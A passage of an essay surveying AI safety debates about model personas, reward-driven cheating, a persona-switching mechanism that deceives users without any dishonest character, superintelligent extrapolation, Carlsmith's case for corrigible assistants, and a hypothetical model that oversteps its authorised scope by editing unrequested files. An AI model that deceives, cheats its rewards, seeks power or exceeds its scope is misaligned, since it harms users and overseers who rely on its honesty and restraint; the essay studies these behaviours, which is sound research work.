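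The control in which users requested the flaws favours the human-like reading. The code was the same and only its social meaning changed, so the training must have acted through something like an understanding of what the conduct implies about a person. A theory of arbitrary strange drives gives no reason to expect this. But the same result makes human-likeness much less reassuring, since people's ideas about character include many evil characters. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* treats malicious personas as a danger in their own right, especially when supervision is too weak to notice cheating. The 2025 experiment used supervised examples and no rewards, but repeatedly rewarding a model for cheating gives it a similar kind of evidence about what sort of character it is.

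### What else might be in the network

The Anthropic researchers don't claim that the Assistant accounts for everything. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end is the masked shoggoth, a network that has its own aims and plays the Assistant for as long as doing so serves those aims. At the other end, the network runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own, like an operating system or a physics engine.

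In between, they imagine a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up and use Alice for everything else. Bob's denial would be true, so the system would deceive users even though none of its characters is dishonest. Inspecting the current persona for signs of lying would not reveal the deception.

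One experiment shows that a trained model can favour the Assistant's preferences even when it is writing the user's words. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the next task. Heads means an easy probability problem, one of Claude's favourite kinds of task, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations that swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model it came from stayed near even odds.

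So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This result is compatible with both the shoggoth view, if the network itself has acquired preferences, and the operating system view, if one character's traits have leaked into the others. But the preference in question is against poisoning a city, so even if it belongs to the network itself, it resembles the Assistant's own preferences.

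Some behaviour doesn't fit any human character well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 is 8, then told the user this was wrong, then apologised and said it was right. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network that portrays the Assistant as well as it can but makes mistakes, like a novelist who believes that water boils at 50 degrees. This may be correct, but it leaves their theory open to the objection that Barnett and colleagues raise against the book. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and inhuman behaviour is a bug, little could count as evidence against it. Marks and colleagues say that text serving a purpose other than portraying the character would count, such as a message hidden in the digits of a story, but nobody has a reliable way to look for such text.

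### Growing past the examples

Reinforcement training can produce purposeful behaviour without a human model to copy. Networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so any aims they have did not come from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect assistants to be different because a network that can already simulate people can use that ability to behave purposefully, and training tends to reuse existing abilities. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

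They accept that the argument may weaken as reinforcement training grows. The evidence on how much this training adds is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, while in another, small models seemed to learn chess skills from scratch. In their experience, the persona view predicted behaviour as well in 2025, when this training expanded greatly, as it had before. This is only an impression, from people who work mostly with one family of models. It agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement training tends to keep a model close to the original, though nobody has shown that for the longest training runs.

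The LessWrong post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona view for today's models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Pretraining text contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement training pushes to that level has to work out how a superhuman Claude would behave in situations that no person has faced or has words for. Its answer depends on how training extends the character. That training consists of enormous numbers of maths and programming problems with a reward at the end of each, which the post likens to growing up on coding tests, heroin and electric shocks. People would instead extend their values by learning and reflecting over a long time.

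The post also points out that much of what reinforcement training improves has little to do with character. A reasoning model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes another and eventually picks the best. A persona can affect which answers the model proposes and which one it picks. For example, a kind robot on its way to the coffee machine either won't think of kicking a baby out of its path or will reject the idea. But training could make the model far better at proposing and choosing answers without a matching increase in the persona's kindness.

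Readers raised two good objections. The first was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no kind superhuman example to follow, so the comparison has to be with a particular method of enhancement and its risks. The second was that training strengthens certain habits all the way up to superintelligence, and those habits should mostly persist, so a model wouldn't choose a new character on discovering that it is superintelligent. The second reader still saw a danger that a persona that had only learned to display virtue would stop once it had enough power, which is a very familiar human failing.

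Neither objection shows that the extended character would be good. They do shift the question from whether pretraining text includes a superintelligence to whether each round of training preserves the traits that mattered in the previous round. Developers can test the latter for as long as they can judge the model's behaviour.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

These questions matter less if a safe AI doesn't need human-like motives. Carlsmith finds step 1 of the book's argument plausible. Models are built very differently from people and sometimes behave very strangely. He cites o3's talk of watchers and illusions as text that might well come from an alien mind. He adds that if such episodes count as bad news, the much larger number of ordinary, helpful conversations should count as good news.

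Carlsmith objects mainly to the book's next step, which he thinks restates an older argument that an AI whose values were even slightly wrong would create a worthless world. For instance, an AI that valued everything people value except variety might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one pleasant moment. That is a reason not to make any AI an all-powerful ruler, and Carlsmith would not trust a human in that position either. But developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely. He argues that such an assistant needs to accept correction and refrain from seizing power, and that nobody has shown that small flaws in its motives would ruin those traits too.

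He doesn't mean total obedience, since an AI could refuse to take part in something abhorrent, as a conscientious objector does, and still let people retrain it or switch it off. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* likewise doesn't assume an AI's character must resemble a person's, and counts rigid obedience to a fixed set of rules as a character.

Carlsmith restates the issue in terms of new situations. Calling a model's motives alien roughly means predicting that it will behave strangely on some inputs unlike those in training. This would lead to catastrophe only if the strange behaviour occurred on the inputs that matter and involved taking power. Image classifiers can behave strangely on some inputs and still work well on the pictures they are usually given. For example, a few carefully chosen changes to a picture of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, which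 no person would do.

This is a strong reply to any argument that goes straight from "alien" to "doomed", but it is weakest at large scale. A model that fails dangerously on one input in a billion will do so about once a day if its copies handle a billion requests a day. A capable agent also searches for unusual ways to reach its goal, so it may create the rare situations that its training didn't cover. Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says the central difficulty is that an AI working hard and inventively towards a long-term result will tend to find that power is useful, and that someone still has to work out how to make such an AI decline it.

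### If a model oversteps its limits

Suppose a developer tests a model before release and finds that it fails the modest standard Carlsmith prefers, because it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. When asked to repair one file, for example, it sometimes changes others. Staying within scope is close to the least one could ask of a safe assistant, and it requires no agreement about ultimate values, so this failure would be a good reason not to rely on the model.

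Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safer by finding and correcting faults, and they could point out that the tests caught this one in time. It would still be unclear whether the same process would work on a model that could hide the fault.

The test result would be weak evidence of an alien mind, because people often overstep their authority too. A builder keen to finish may knock down a wall that the owner never mentioned. A model could do something similar because it misread its instructions, because training rewarded finished tasks more consistently than it penalised shortcuts, or because the Assistant had taken on the character of an employee who gets results and apologises later. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, the model had misunderstood. If the behaviour continues until developers penalise the shortcuts themselves,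 the rewards caused it. If it changes along with unrelated traits such as honesty, as in Betley's experiment, the character is the likelier cause. Behaviour would be evidence of alien motives only if it persisted through all of these changes and served an end that neither the rewards nor human writing could explain.
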